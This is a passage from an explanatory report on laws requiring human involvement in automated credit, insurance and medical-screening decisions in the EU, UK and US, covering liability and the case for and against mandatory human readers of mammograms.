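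Under the SCHUFA judgment, the influence of a score matters more than who signs the decision. A case might therefore still fall under Article 22 if the underwriter nearly always follows the score. But underwriters can agree with a good score for independent reasons, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that they rely on it heavily. A lender could get better evidence by withholding the score from underwriters on some referred applications and comparing those decisions with ones made with the score.

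European consumers have had a broader right for many loans since 20 November 2026, when the rules in the new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. If a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review, even if the processing isn't the sole basis for the decision.

Article 22 gives health data extra protection. A solely automated decision can use it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This rule could affect life insurance decisions made entirely by software. It could also affect autonomous clearing, if closing a woman's mammogram as normal counts as a decision with significant effects. Missing a cancer has a significant effect, but a correct normal result changes little, so the answer may depend on whether courts consider the outcome of the individual case or the type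 of decision.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not AI that detects financial fraud. They also include AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment.

Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the right training and authority.

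None of these rules requires a person to look at every case. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a company can argue that monitoring groups of cases is enough. Vara presents its monitoring system, ATMON, as the oversight that the Act requires.

The duty hasn't started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

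| Type of high-risk system | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, life insurance and health insurance | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duty applies to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those in state-run screening programmes, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. According to Cooley, companies can also keep selling new copies of an unchanged older model without meeting the new duties. This gives them a reason not to improve an older product, even though it may need frequent updates to stay accurate. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and it isn't clear which updates of that kind would count as significant.

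### The UK's 2025 reform

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that have applied since February 2026. Companies can now make most significant decisions by software alone without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information.

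The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, companies must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, such as a credit score, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Under the Act, a British lender can refuse loan applications automatically and have a person review only the refusals that applicants contest. This saves the most staff time but, like any appeal system, misses wrong refusals that applicants don't contest.

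### Refusals of medical care in the US

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, but does not stop it from approving care. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue can make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers also may not base a decision solely on data about groups of patients. A length-of-stay estimate based on similar past patients, like those from UnitedHealth's nH Predict, therefore couldn't be the only basis for ending care.

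Other states have similar laws. Texas bars software from making an adverse decision, even in part, and Arizona requires the medical director to use independent judgment before a denial. But federal law largely prevents states from regulating the health plans of employers that pay their staff's medical costs themselves, and it overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage. Federal Medicare rules do require a suitable health professional to review medical-necessity denials in Medicare Advantage.

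Traditional Medicare is testing AI-assisted review. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval (prior authorization) for more than a dozen procedures since January 2026. Technology companies review the requests and can use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial. Traditional Medicare had previously used prior authorization very sparingly (Yaver, 2026, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*).

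The companies' pay gives them an incentive to deny requests, which works against the safeguard. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the government calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient appeals and wins. If WISeR patients appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2023, companies would lose the payment for about one denial in ten.

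In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that federal officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients describe errors and delays. Between January and March, the agency that runs Medicare wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained these letters and other records by suing the agency. In the group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes that earlier records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm.

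These records show that the agency found denial patterns it wanted explained, even though clinician review was mandatory. They can't show how many denials were wrong or whether the AI caused them.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, but it could cite "too many recent credit applications" if that was a real reason.

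The rule applies equally to people and software, so a lender can't use a model whose refusals it can't explain. The notice helps an applicant whose credit record contains a mistake. It doesn't help much if the record is correct but incomplete, because the lender has no general duty to reconsider. A small business whose income has just recovered, for example, might need an underwriter who can look at new documents.

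### Tests of real review

A law that requires a human decision can lead a company to have someone approve whatever the software proposes. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 that companies can't avoid the article through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied this idea to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts. Uber said its staff reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

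California's law comes close to describing real review because it lists what the clinician must consider. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a refusal, the average for Cigna's doctors using PxDx, couldn't meet that standard. But the law sets no minimum time, and a doctor could open every file and still accept every proposed refusal.

A regulator can first check whether an insurer has enough doctors to review the requests it refuses. If its doctors refuse 30,000 requests a month and a proper review takes four minutes, the reviews take 2,000 hours a month, and the insurer needs about 13 full-time doctors. An insurer with three would have to explain the shortfall. Adequate staffing doesn't prove that the reviews are careful, so a stronger test is to add cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue and see whether they catch the errors.

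Training may help less than the AI Act implies, since physicians with AI training were still much less accurate when some of the AI's advice was wrong. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline caught some wrong scores because they had independent information and could override the software. These findings support a legal duty to give reviewers such information and the power to override, in addition to a duty to warn them about automation bias.

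### Liability when no person read the case

When a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient can sue the radiologist or the hospital for negligence. If only software read the image, the patient may still have a claim against the clinic for choosing unsuitable software, using it outside its intended purpose or failing to follow up a result. The other main party the patient could sue is the software's manufacturer.

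A claim against the manufacturer can be difficult because a miss doesn't prove that the software was defective. In its main study, IDx-DR missed about one in eight people with more than mild disease while working as intended. The patient may have to show that the software performed worse than the company promised, that its warnings were inadequate or that a safer design was available. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry suitable insurance, but a court wouldn't have to follow it.

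The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. A court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. Older products stay under the previous directive, which didn't mention software. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped people bring negligence claims.

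Liability in these cases may depend on who sets the threshold. If the manufacturer sets it and monitors the results, as Vara does, the manufacturer is an obvious defendant. If a hospital loosens the threshold to save more work, it may take on part of the responsibility. A contract can divide the costs between the two, but it can't normally remove an injured patient's rights.

Adding a doctor who reviews cases only nominally can make liability clearer without making patients safer. By signing, the doctor becomes responsible for errors they had little chance to catch under the workflow.

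### The case for and against a required reader

Supporters of requiring a human reader can point to cases where people had information the AI lacked, such as the earlier mammograms available to the Danish radiologists who found cancers in low-risk cases. A reader also lets the hospital keep checking the software. The published trials don't yet show what happens to women in a programme that leaves mammograms unread by a person.

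Opponents of requiring a human reader can answer that the reader's time could do more good elsewhere, since radiologists in PRAIM found very few cancers among the cases tagged normal. The requirement can also reduce access. In the ACCESS trial, young people were far more likely to complete the AI eye test than an examination by a specialist. Where the AI is much more accurate than people, having people decide every case can lower accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues predicted for fact-checking with a newer model.

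Where the law should require a professional depends on which error does more harm. In health insurance, a wrong refusal is usually worse for the patient than a wrong approval, so California lets software approve claims but requires a clinician to refuse them. The same reasoning applied to breast screening would let software recall women but require a person to clear them. Vara's certificate allows the reverse, because normal mammograms make up most of the work. A programme that uses it accepts a small risk of the more harmful error to save a lot of work, and therefore needs stronger evidence than an insurer that automates approvals.

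A permanent ban on unread cases would also make that evidence harder to collect, because researchers could never observe how readers behave when nobody checks the cleared cases. Lawmakers could let AI systems clear cases at a few sites for a limited period, provided the sites link every cleared case to a cancer registry and return to full reading if monitoring fails.
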